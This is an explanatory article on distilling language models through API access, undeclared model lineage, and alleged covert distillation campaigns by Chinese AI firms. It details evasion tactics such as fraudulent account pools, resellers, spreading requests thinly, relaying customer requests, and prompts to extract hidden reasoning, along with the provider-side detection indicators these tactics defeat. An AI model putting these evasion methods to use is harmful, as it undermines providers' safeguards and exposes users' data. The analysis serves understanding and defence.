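# Distillation through API access and undeclared model lineages: finding out what a model descends from, and what follows

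## What distillation is and how one model can descend from another

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique began as a way of compressing a large, slow model into a small, fast one, and companies still use it for that. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now also use it to learn from another company's model. They send that model questions, collect the answers and train their own model on them. The new model then gets part of its behaviour from the older one, whether or not the developer documents this.

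Customers usually use a commercial model through an API (application programming interface), which accepts a request and returns a reply, together called an exchange. The API gives no access to the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Some developers instead publish the weights for others to download and modify, which makes the model open-weight. A model can descend from either kind, but the mechanism differs, and it determines what kind of evidence the descent leaves.

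### The stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's weights over an enormous body of text so that the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on a later model built on V3's pre-trained base.

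Next, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples, continuing the same next-token training on a far smaller collection of requests paired with good answers. This teaches the model to respond to a request rather than merely continue it. Either people or another model can write the answers, and when another model writes them, the fine-tuning is distillation.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from ready-made answers. A scorer rates the attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, the scorer can be a simple rule that compares the final number with the known solution. For open-ended requests, it is usually a second model trained to predict human preferences.

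### Matching probabilities and copying text

Distillation takes two main forms. Let *x* be a request, *y* an answer made of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, *p* the probabilities that the teacher computes and *q* those of the student. In the first form the student learns to reproduce the teacher's whole probability distribution at every position *j* of the answer, over every token *k* in the vocabulary *V*:

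$$L_{\text{dist}} = \sum_j \sum_{k \in V} p(k \mid x, y_{<j}) \, \log \frac{p(k \mid x, y_{<j})}{q(k \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probability to every token, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wrote the same objective as a cross-entropy, which differs from the divergence only by a term that does not depend on the student.

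The second form uses nothing but text. The teacher writes an answer, and the student trains on it exactly as it would on an answer by a person:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_j \log q(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}), \qquad y \text{ sampled from } p$$

A made-up example shows the difference. A model is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and only four continuations have more than a negligible probability.

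| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Sydney | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.005 |
| Melbourne | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Paris | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.080 |

The teacher writes "Canberra" nine times in ten. On that text both students have the same loss, −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, even though student B gives Paris a higher probability than Sydney. The first form distinguishes them immediately, because student A's divergence from the teacher is zero and student B's is about 0.21. Training on the single word "Canberra" also pushes either student's probability for that word towards 1, above the teacher's 0.9.

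The small probabilities matter because they record which mistakes the teacher considers near misses. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the example of an image classifier that has only a slight chance of taking a BMW for a garbage truck, yet is many times likelier to do that than to take it for a carrot. To make such ratios count in training, they divided the raw scores *z* behind the probabilities by a temperature *T*:

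$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Setting *T* = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and a higher value flattens it. With *T* = 2 in the example above, the probability of Canberra falls from 0.90 to about 0.67 and that of Sydney rises from 0.08 to about 0.20, so Sydney counts for more in the loss. Both models use the same temperature during training, and the student uses *T* = 1 afterwards.

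In principle, the second form can still convey the teacher's probabilities. If a developer asked the teacher the same question thousands of times, "Sydney" would turn up in about 8% of the answers, and Kim and Rush point out that the text loss, averaged over the teacher's samples, equals the loss against its full distribution over complete answers. In practice, a training set has too few samples for this, because it typically holds one answer per request, while real answers run to hundreds of tokens and the number of possible sequences multiplies with each token. In Kim and Rush's German-to-English test, the single translation they took from the teacher for each sentence accounted for an average of 1.3% of the teacher's probability.

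Training a student only on the teacher's text loses information, but it doesn't necessarily make the student worse. Kim and Rush found that it worked better than matching the teacher's word probabilities for English-to-German translation, and about as well for Thai-to-English. A student too small to reproduce everything the teacher computes may do better by imitating one good answer.

### Why an API usually yields only text

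The first form needs the teacher's probabilities for its entire vocabulary at each position. Anyone who has the weights can compute them, but an API customer generally cannot. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats access to text alone as the normal condition for distilling a proprietary model such as OpenAI's GPT-5. The paper also describes a problem that would remain even if the provider returned probabilities. Two models often split text into tokens differently, in which case their probabilities cover different vocabularies.

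Some APIs have returned some of the model's probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that gave the probability of each token written and of up to five alternatives. Five would have covered the whole Canberra example, but they cover much less when dozens of continuations are plausible. The evidence for recent models is patchy and comes mostly from customers' own tests. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, got a few alternatives from some GPT-5 versions and error messages from others. A user of Google's forum reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that two recent Gemini models returned no probabilities, though an older one had. Because such settings change between versions, anyone judging whether a student could have learned from a particular teacher's probabilities has to establish what the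 API returned at the time.

*SODA* (2026) calls fine-tuning on the teacher's text the dominant approach where only text is available. It is attractive in practice because a developer who already fine-tunes models only has to change the source of the examples.

### Reasoning traces and grades

Some of the text a teacher returns is much more useful than the rest for training a student. Since late 2024, many leading models have written out a reasoning trace before answering. In this long working text, the model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes abandons it. Providers often hide the trace or show only a summary.

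One of the training examples that Guo and colleagues print shows why a student gains more from the trace than from the answer alone. The problem is to find the one positive integer that makes a certain minimum a whole number, and the answer is 12. A student trained only on that answer has a token or two to learn from, and they help with hardly any other problem. In the trace, the teacher sets up the minimisation, goes back over the steps because a result looks too simple, factors an equation and verifies the solution, and every token is a training target. Mathematical examples in that collection average about 6,100 tokens. Guo and colleagues observe that answers written by people often leave out the reflection and checking.

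Reinforcement learning can still use an answer without its reasoning trace to score the student's attempts, but the student must then discover a working method by itself, which takes a great deal of computation. Guo and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on traces, using models with 32 billion weights. The model trained by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps solved 47.0% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while the one fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output solved 72.6%. These are the developer's own measurements, and they don't include a student fine-tuned on the same answers with the traces removed, which would directly test what the traces contribute.

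A teacher can also score answers that the student writes, and reinforcement learning then raises the probability of the answers that scored well. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) used a version of this as a baseline in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 rated the answers of a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family for helpfulness and harmlessness on a scale from 1 to 10, and the training maximised the average of the two ratings. A separate judge model preferred the trained version to the original in 72.4% of the comparisons that had a winner. Gemma wrote none of the text on which the student trained, but its ratings are also outputs, so the student counts as distilled. A search of the training text for Gemma's phrasing would miss the connection.

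When the teacher supplies text but no grades, a developer can build a substitute grader. Chi and colleagues trained an auxiliary model to distinguish GPT-5's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers the auxiliary model scored as closer to GPT-5's.

### From 2015 to January 2025

Hinton and colleagues, then at Google, named distillation and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. They used it to compress models in-house. They averaged ten speech-recognition models of the kind used in Android's voice search, then trained a single model to match the average. The single model kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained from averaging, at a tenth of the size. Another of their experiments is more relevant to ancestry. They trained a student to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's probabilities, but left every image of a 3 out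 of the student's training set. After they corrected one setting that made the student too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The student had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits, which shows that a student can acquire something that no example in its training set openly displays.

Kim and Rush extended distillation to whole sentences in 2016. In *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford publicly used it to train one company's model on the output of another's. They started from LLaMA 7B, whose weights Meta had released to researchers. Using 175 human-written examples as a pattern, they prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 through its API to generate 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning took three hours and less than $100 of rented computing.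 In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89, though the judges were five of the project's own members and the test covered only single requests. Taori and colleagues named both source models and restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade developing competing models.

In January 2025 DeepSeek published six distilled models alongside DeepSeek-R1. It made them by fine-tuning Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples, without using reinforcement learning on the distilled models. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek kept only correct solutions. The company declared all this, and even the models' names include the teacher, the method and the model that supplied the weights, as in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

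By then distillation was ordinary practice. Developers train the smaller models in a family on the larger ones, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the standard types of distillation. Companies also distil other companies' models with permission, under a contract or an open-weight licence. Evidence that one model learned from another therefore doesn't by itself show misconduct.

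### Two kinds of ancestry

A model's lineage is all the models it descends from. Weight ancestry means copying another model's weights and training them further, which is how Alpaca descends from LLaMA 7B. Output ancestry means training on another model's outputs without copying its weights, which is how Alpaca descends from text-davinci-003, whose weights Alpaca's Stanford developers never had. One model can have several ancestors of each kind. In Wiliński and colleagues' main experiment, the student's weights came from Qwen, its example answers came from GPT-5.1, and its reward used Gemma's ratings.

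Undeclared lineage is ancestry that the developer has not disclosed, whether or not anyone had forbidden it. If the Stanford group had described Alpaca only as "a fine-tuned LLaMA model" when releasing it, without giving the source of the 52,000 answers, they would have declared its descent from LLaMA but not from text-davinci-003.

The developer may not know the full lineage either. Guo and colleagues report that some web pages in V3's pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have indirectly picked up knowledge from them. They say they did not deliberately include such text in the last phase of pre-training. They trained DeepSeek-R1 from that base model, and trained the six distilled students on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

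## The routes by which one developer's model comes to depend on another's

A developer can come to depend on another company's model by building on its weights, collecting its answers, training on text the model wrote for somebody else, using the model to grade or filter training data, or passing customers' requests to it. These routes leave different kinds of evidence, held by different parties, and a developer can use several of them for the same model.

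| Route | What passes to the dependent model | Trace left | Who can see the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building on open weights | The weights themselves, altered by further training | Similar weights; leftover file and model names | Anyone, if the new weights are public; otherwise the developer and its hosting company |
| Collecting answers through an API | The teacher's text, sometimes with reasoning traces | Request and account records; the teacher's habits in the student's answers | The provider sees the requests but not the training; outsiders see only the student's answers |
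| Training on text that other models wrote | The same kind of text, often from several teachers | The dataset and its description; habits in the answers | Anyone, if the developer names a public dataset; for web text, perhaps not even the developer |
| Using a model as grader or filter | Its preferences, as scores or choices | Grading requests; the developer's training code | The grader's provider, if it hosts the model; otherwise only the developer |
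| Relaying customers' live requests | Nothing, unless the developer trains on the replies | Forwarded requests and their replies | The two companies and any intermediary; rarely the customer |

### Building on open weights without saying so

A developer can download the weights of another developer's model, train them further on its own data and release the result under a new name. Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes an AI code editor, released Composer 2 this way in March 2026. According to VentureBeat, the announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. A developer posting as Fynn inspected the traffic leaving their own copy of the editor and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", where "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning.

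A Cursor vice president, Lee Robinson, confirmed the connection within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. By 21 March, The Decoder had added the Kimi base to its launch coverage, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. Cursor therefore had permission to build on the weights but did not declare the model's ancestry, which VentureBeat thought might have breached the attribution terms of Kimi's licence.

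The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later documented the descent properly. It names Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, as the base model and says that Cursor chose it for its running costs and its results on internal tests, including how well it predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor continued the pre-training on mostly code, fine-tuned the model briefly on coding tasks and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated sessions of its editor.

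eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported Robinson's estimate that Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2. (The Decoder has him speaking of a quarter of the pre-training, which is a different quantity.) Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint, but *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) put Cursor's own share at 85%. If both figures count computation in the same way, and Moonshot's work is one unit, Cursor added three units for Composer 2 and about 5.7 for Composer 2.5. The share attributed to Kimi fell because Cursor used more computation, though the model's ancestry was unchanged. A percentage of computation measures effort, so a buyer can't use it to work out how much of the model's behaviour comes from its parent.

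Finding the evidence in this case also took luck. Cursor offers Composer only through its own products, so outsiders had no weights to compare with Kimi's, and Fynn's proof depended on a label that Cursor could have changed at any time. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for the previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

### Collecting a teacher's answers through an API

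A developer can send requests to another developer's model and fine-tune its own model on the answers, as a Stanford group did openly and for research with Alpaca. Commercial developers have more reason not to disclose this, since the big providers' terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

One of the few admissions comes from the United States, where Elon Musk testified on 30 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. A lawyer asked him whether xAI, his company, which makes the Grok chatbot, had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk first called this a general practice among AI companies, then conceded that xAI had "partly" done so, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI Models for Grok Training*. Techlusive's *Elon Musk reveals xAI relied on OpenAI models "partly" to train Grok* (2026) adds that he gave this answer only when pressed, and The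 Sun Daily's *Musk admits OpenAI used to train xAI models* (2026) carried the same admission from the German news agency dpa.

Musk's testimony is good evidence that xAI used OpenAI's models in training, because he was speaking in court and had nothing to gain by conceding it. It is poor evidence of how much, since the reports don't give the OpenAI model, the version of Grok or the number of exchanges. Musk also said that it was standard practice "to use other AIs to validate your AI", which might mean grading training data or only testing a finished model. Testing alone wouldn't make Grok a descendant of OpenAI's models. His remark about other companies was convenient for him and doesn't establish what any of them did.

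The largest allegations concern Chinese companies. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accuses seven of them of covert distillation and attributes by far the most exchanges, over 151 million, to Alibaba. A developer can also collect another model's answers indirectly, through a reseller. Anthropic says that MiniMax, one of the seven, set up a shell company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that MiniMax did so to harvest the customers' exchanges. It bases this inference partly on the absence of Chinese models from the service, which is weak support because an ordinary reseller would also concentrate on models that its customers can't easily get elsewhere.

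### The Reuters review of Chinese records

Some Chinese researchers have described the practice openly. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times in November 2026, reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. Reuters concludes that distillation of American models has spread in China from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. The records describe researchers collecting answers and code from the models, companies writing software to automate the work, and specialist staff preparing the material for training.

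Reuters describes three papers in some detail:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.
- In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models.
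- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to organise such tasks.

None of the three organisations responded to Reuters. The papers are still strong evidence because they identify both the teacher and the student.

The review is much weaker as a measure of how common the practice is. Reuters doesn't explain how it selected the 300 records or how many of them describe a model trained on the output of American models, and it gives no comparable count for any other country. A recruitment notice shows that a company wants people for this work, but not that a particular model resulted from it. The government documents encourage distillation for industry but, as Reuters notes, don't instruct anyone to distil American models. Records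 of this kind will also miss the developers an auditor most needs to find, those who left no public record.

Reuters's sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official said that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

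### Training on text that other models wrote

Once somebody has collected a teacher's answers, a second developer can train on them without opening an account with the teacher's provider. The Stanford group published Alpaca's 52,000 examples along with the model. Any model fine-tuned on them has text-davinci-003 as an ancestor, but OpenAI's records contain nothing about its developer. A model trained on the Shanghai dataset would have two ancestors, because o1 wrote the answers and GPT-4o mini translated them.

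Such collections are also for sale. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that applications and routing services between Claude and its users had logged and sold these conversations. If so, Anthropic's request records would show only the intermediaries and their customers. An investigator would need evidence of the sale or of the training itself to connect SenseTime to the data.

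A dataset has a name and usually a description, but web text has neither. A developer that gathers billions of pages for pre-training picks up answers that people pasted from chatbots, and the pages may not identify which model wrote them. DeepSeek volunteered that this had happened to its V3 model, but it doesn't say how much V3 learned from OpenAI's answers, and that would be hard to work out afterwards.

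### Using another company's model as a grader or filter

Another company's model can shape a student by grading alone, as Gemma did for the small Qwen model, and the grades can carry very little information. Suppose a student writes eight answers to each of 10,000 requests and the grader picks the best answer to each. The developer gets 10,000 training examples, all in the student's own words. A choice among eight carries at most three bits of information, so the grader contributes at most 30,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes. But if the grader consistently picks the more cautious answers, the student will become more cautious by training on them.

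Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, used Claude to judge its models' outputs, to score and filter training data, and to clean reasoning traces it had already harvested. Cleaning is a mixed case because a model that rewrites a trace adds its own wording. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in the cleaning stage over ten days of June, but it also says that most of the more than three million exchanges it attributes to Zhipu in that period were for cleaning. Both can be true only if Anthropic is counting more than one kind of cleaning.

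Anthropic says that in a later campaign, Zhipu collected solutions to cybersecurity challenges from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. A student model trained on the graded solutions would have one company's model as its teacher and another's as its grader. Claude's provider can record the grading requests, but a developer that runs an open-weight grader on its own computers leaves no record of the grading anywhere else.

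### Passing customers' live requests to another company's model

Another form of dependence is relaying, in which company X forwards a customer's request to company Y's model and returns the answer under X's name. This becomes distillation only if X also keeps the answers and trains on them. The Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) points out that a buyer judging the quality of a relayed answer is judging Y's model and learns little about what X's model can do.

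On 10 September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing both. It says that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, the great majority to the Opus models, and showed users the replies as Kimi's. The requests came through 5,380 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot then allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning traces from them for training.

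According to Anthropic, DeepSeek identified requests that reached its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and forwarded those of selected users to Opus. Anthropic gives no separate count of the forwarded requests. Its figure of over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July covers everything it attributes to DeepSeek, and its figure of 23 million for Moonshot from May to July covers far more than relaying. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, a Bloomberg story, says that the phone maker Xiaomi engaged in similar practices, but Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi served Claude's answers to its users. Anthropic instead accuses Xiaomi of replaying users' saved sessions through Claude to produce training data.

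The customers' data went along with the requests. Anthropic lists these examples:

- A Kimi user, whom it considers likely to have ties to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data on one person from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.
- An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise gave Kimi internal code and working login credentials from several companies.
- An employee of a Chinese technology company gave DeepSeek the specifications and strategic objectives of a major AI programme.
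- An IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Defence Ministry exposed working credentials for a government database through DeepSeek.
- Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police sent their requests to DeepSeek.

Anthropic is less certain about what the customers knew than its headlines suggest. It writes that Moonshot "silently forwarded" requests, and elsewhere that labs did so without users' knowledge or permission. But it also says it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified its customers, and it calls DeepSeek's customers only "likely" unaware. Anthropic can see what arrived at its servers, but not the notices and contracts that the two companies gave their users.

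Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request sent outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation, but it was responding to the US government's earlier claims, not the relaying allegation. The evidence for that allegation is in the records of a company that competes with those it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect those records.

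The Chinese authorities are in a better position to check. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had opened an investigation into the two companies. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reported that officials, concerned that military, policing and corporate information had reached the United States, interviewed executives and staff at both companies' offices. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, wrote that the regulator had summoned all seven companies before concentrating on these two. As of 22 September, it had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. The investigation doesn't itself establish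 the allegation, but it could test it against the forwarding companies' own systems. Because it concerns leaked data, it might well confirm the relaying without determining whether anyone trained on the answers.

### A chain of four models

Honest developers can still leave most of a model's lineage undisclosed. For example, the developers of four hypothetical models, A to D, might each name only their own model's immediate parent.

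| Model | How its developer made it | Parent named | Ancestors not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trained from scratch on text by people | None | None |
| B | New weights, fine-tuned on A's answers | A | None |
| C | B's weights, trained further | B | A |
| D | New weights, fine-tuned on C's answers | C | A and B |

A buyer of D learns about C, but to find B and A, the buyer has to look up C's documentation and then B's. This search fails if either developer has withdrawn its documentation or never published any. Comparing weights would connect C to B, but it would find nothing for D because D's developer started from new weights. D's training examples still came from C, which was built on B and, through B, on A's answers. C and D therefore both have undeclared lineage, even though every statement in the documentation is accurate.

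Real models tend to have more than one parent, which widens the gap. If every model had two, D could have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 ancestors within three generations, and its developer would name two of them. The name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for instance, gives both immediate parents, but a reader has to read DeepSeek's paper to learn about V3 and the OpenAI answers in the web pages V3 was trained on.

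Composer 2 may be the product of a similar chain. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, then Composer 2 also descends from Claude, and Cursor may have had no way of knowing. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, but this doesn't establish that any of those exchanges went into K2.5. In July the US government accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China replied that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). The 23 million exchanges that Anthropic dates to May, June and July came too late to affect Composer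 2, which Cursor released in March.

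## Detecting a distillation campaign from the provider's records

The company that hosts a model can record who sends it requests and what the model replies. To detect a distillation campaign, the company's investigators have to find, among millions of ordinary customers, a group of accounts collecting answers for training, and then work out who runs them. Most public allegations of distillation rest at least partly on such records.

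### What a provider can see

For each account, a provider has the sign-up details, the payment method and the network addresses its requests came from. For each request, it has the time, the model used, metadata about the sending software and usually the text.

The provider's records have gaps, however. A customer who goes through a reseller or a cloud company may appear only as part of that intermediary's traffic. Some services also have zero data retention, which means nobody stores the text. In its September report, Anthropic describes a platform for life-science researchers that used such a service to hide the content of its requests.

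Most of the indicators below come from two documents. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distillation in February. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) is a joint US advisory issued on 8 September by the National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI. The last column of the table gives possible innocent explanations, which neither document discusses.

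| Indicator | Published by | Why it suggests a campaign | Who else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new account reaches maximum usage immediately | NSA, CISA and FBI | The operator expects a ban and uses the account while it lasts | A company moving its software from another provider |
| Usage is far too high for the subscription | NSA, CISA and FBI | A team of developers shares one subscription | A programmer running several coding agents |
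| An account sends requests at the rate of a large company | NSA, CISA and FBI | Software is collecting answers in bulk | A small firm with a popular product |
| Accounts share payment methods and send requests in step | Anthropic | One operator spreads the load | A reseller's unrelated customers |
| Hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on one request | Anthropic | The operator is generating training examples | Users of an app that adds the same instructions to every request |
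| Requests ask the model to write out its reasoning | Anthropic | Reasoning traces are valuable training data | Students, or programmers checking an answer |

Round-the-clock use is a related sign, because a person working alone has to sleep. It is weak evidence by itself, since many companies run automated jobs overnight.

Usage limits would catch only some of the alleged campaigns. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. The customer requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed to Claude averaged fewer than six per account per day. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, described requests spread even more thinly. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reported that 16,000 requests came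 from more than 4,000 users on the two busiest days. That is about four each, which any casual user might send. The requests shared a pattern designed to extract hidden reasoning.

### From an anomaly to a cluster of accounts

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when very few accounts belong to a campaign. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to a campaign, and a detector flags 90% of the campaign's accounts and 0.1% of the rest. It flags 4,500 campaign accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so more than two-thirds of its alarms are false.

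Investigators can reduce false alarms by looking for links between the flagged accounts. Suppose 60% of the flagged campaign accounts and 1% of the flagged innocent ones share a payment card with another flagged account. Keeping only the accounts that share a card leaves 2,700 campaign accounts and about 100 innocent ones, so fewer than 4% of the remaining accounts are innocent. But the investigators have then missed 2,300 of the campaign's 5,000 accounts.

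These figures are based on the assumption that innocent customers rarely have such links, which isn't true of a reseller's customers. Those customers may share payment methods, network addresses and timing because the reseller supplies all three. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation requests mixed with unrelated customers' requests. Clustering might correctly identify the reseller but provide little evidence of which customer was distilling.

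Other kinds of abuse can look like distillation in a provider's records. In another case from Anthropic's September report, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run thousands of fake personas on dating apps. It reached Claude through Chinese resellers and throwaway accounts, gave the model standing instructions, and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic attributes a little over 400,000 exchanges over 20 days to Xiaomi's alleged distillation campaign. By volume and method of access alone, the dating studio would look like the bigger distiller, so investigators also need to examine the content and purpose of the requests.

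Anthropic gives no error rates for its detectors in either report. An auditor could ask for the rule that assigned accounts to a cluster, and for the results of applying the same rule to customers Anthropic knows are legitimate.

### From a cluster to a named company

Anthropic says that it attributed all three of the February campaigns "with high confidence". It used network addresses, request metadata and information about the infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It gives some details for each:

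- **DeepSeek:** Accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers at the company.
- **Moonshot:** Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The campaign used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made it harder to recognise as a single operation.
- **MiniMax:** Metadata and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

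A match with named employees is the strongest of these pieces of evidence, because it is unlikely to happen by chance. The quick switch to a new model is much weaker evidence, since ordinary developers also switch on release day. The match with MiniMax's product plans would be more convincing if Anthropic had published a prediction before MiniMax released its model.

Evidence about a few accounts doesn't necessarily apply to the whole cluster. If 40 accounts out of 5,000 carry details of a company's staff, the other 4,960 belong to the same campaign only if the operator serves nobody else. This is a problem for the Alibaba allegation. Anthropic says some accounts in Alibaba's two main pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, but it doesn't say whether it removed those requests from Alibaba's total.

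Agreement between accusers is weaker evidence than it seems if they exchange information before reaching their conclusions. Anthropic shares its technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. OpenAI shared its findings on Moonshot through government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Both companies and the US government have accused Moonshot, but outsiders can't tell how far the three relied on the same evidence. The US agencies also accuse StepFun of distilling four Claude models, but none of the ten accusations Anthropic made in February and September was against StepFun, so the agencies may have had other evidence for that claim.

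OpenAI's attribution is narrower than many of the headlines suggested. It linked people working on behalf of Moonshot to a "core cluster" of the activity and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the link and declined to provide any "for security reasons". Publishing the signals it relied on could help future operators evade detection, but OpenAI could show them to an independent auditor in confidence.

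Some of the early requests could also have come from independent researchers. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers were testing a related weakness in the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, just when OpenAI recorded the first low-volume activity. Their tests wouldn't explain the thousands of users later in the month.

### The public allegations in 2026

In a February letter to the US House Select Committee on China, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from American models automatically and used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), in a summary labelled as AI-generated, adds that OpenAI saw most of this activity coming from China, with occasional traces from Russia.

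The government's first allegation in the table comes from a White House memo, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Its July accusation against Moonshot appears in OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). The June figures for Alibaba come from Risky Business' *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. A dash means the sources named here give no figure.

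| Date | Accuser | Accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | – | – | – |
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 24,000 across all three companies | – |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Included above | – |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Included above | – |
| April | White House | Entities "principally based in China" | – | – | – |
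| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June |
| July | US government | Moonshot | – | – | – |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Zhipu (Z.ai) | "Millions" | – | Since at least late 2024 |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | May to July |
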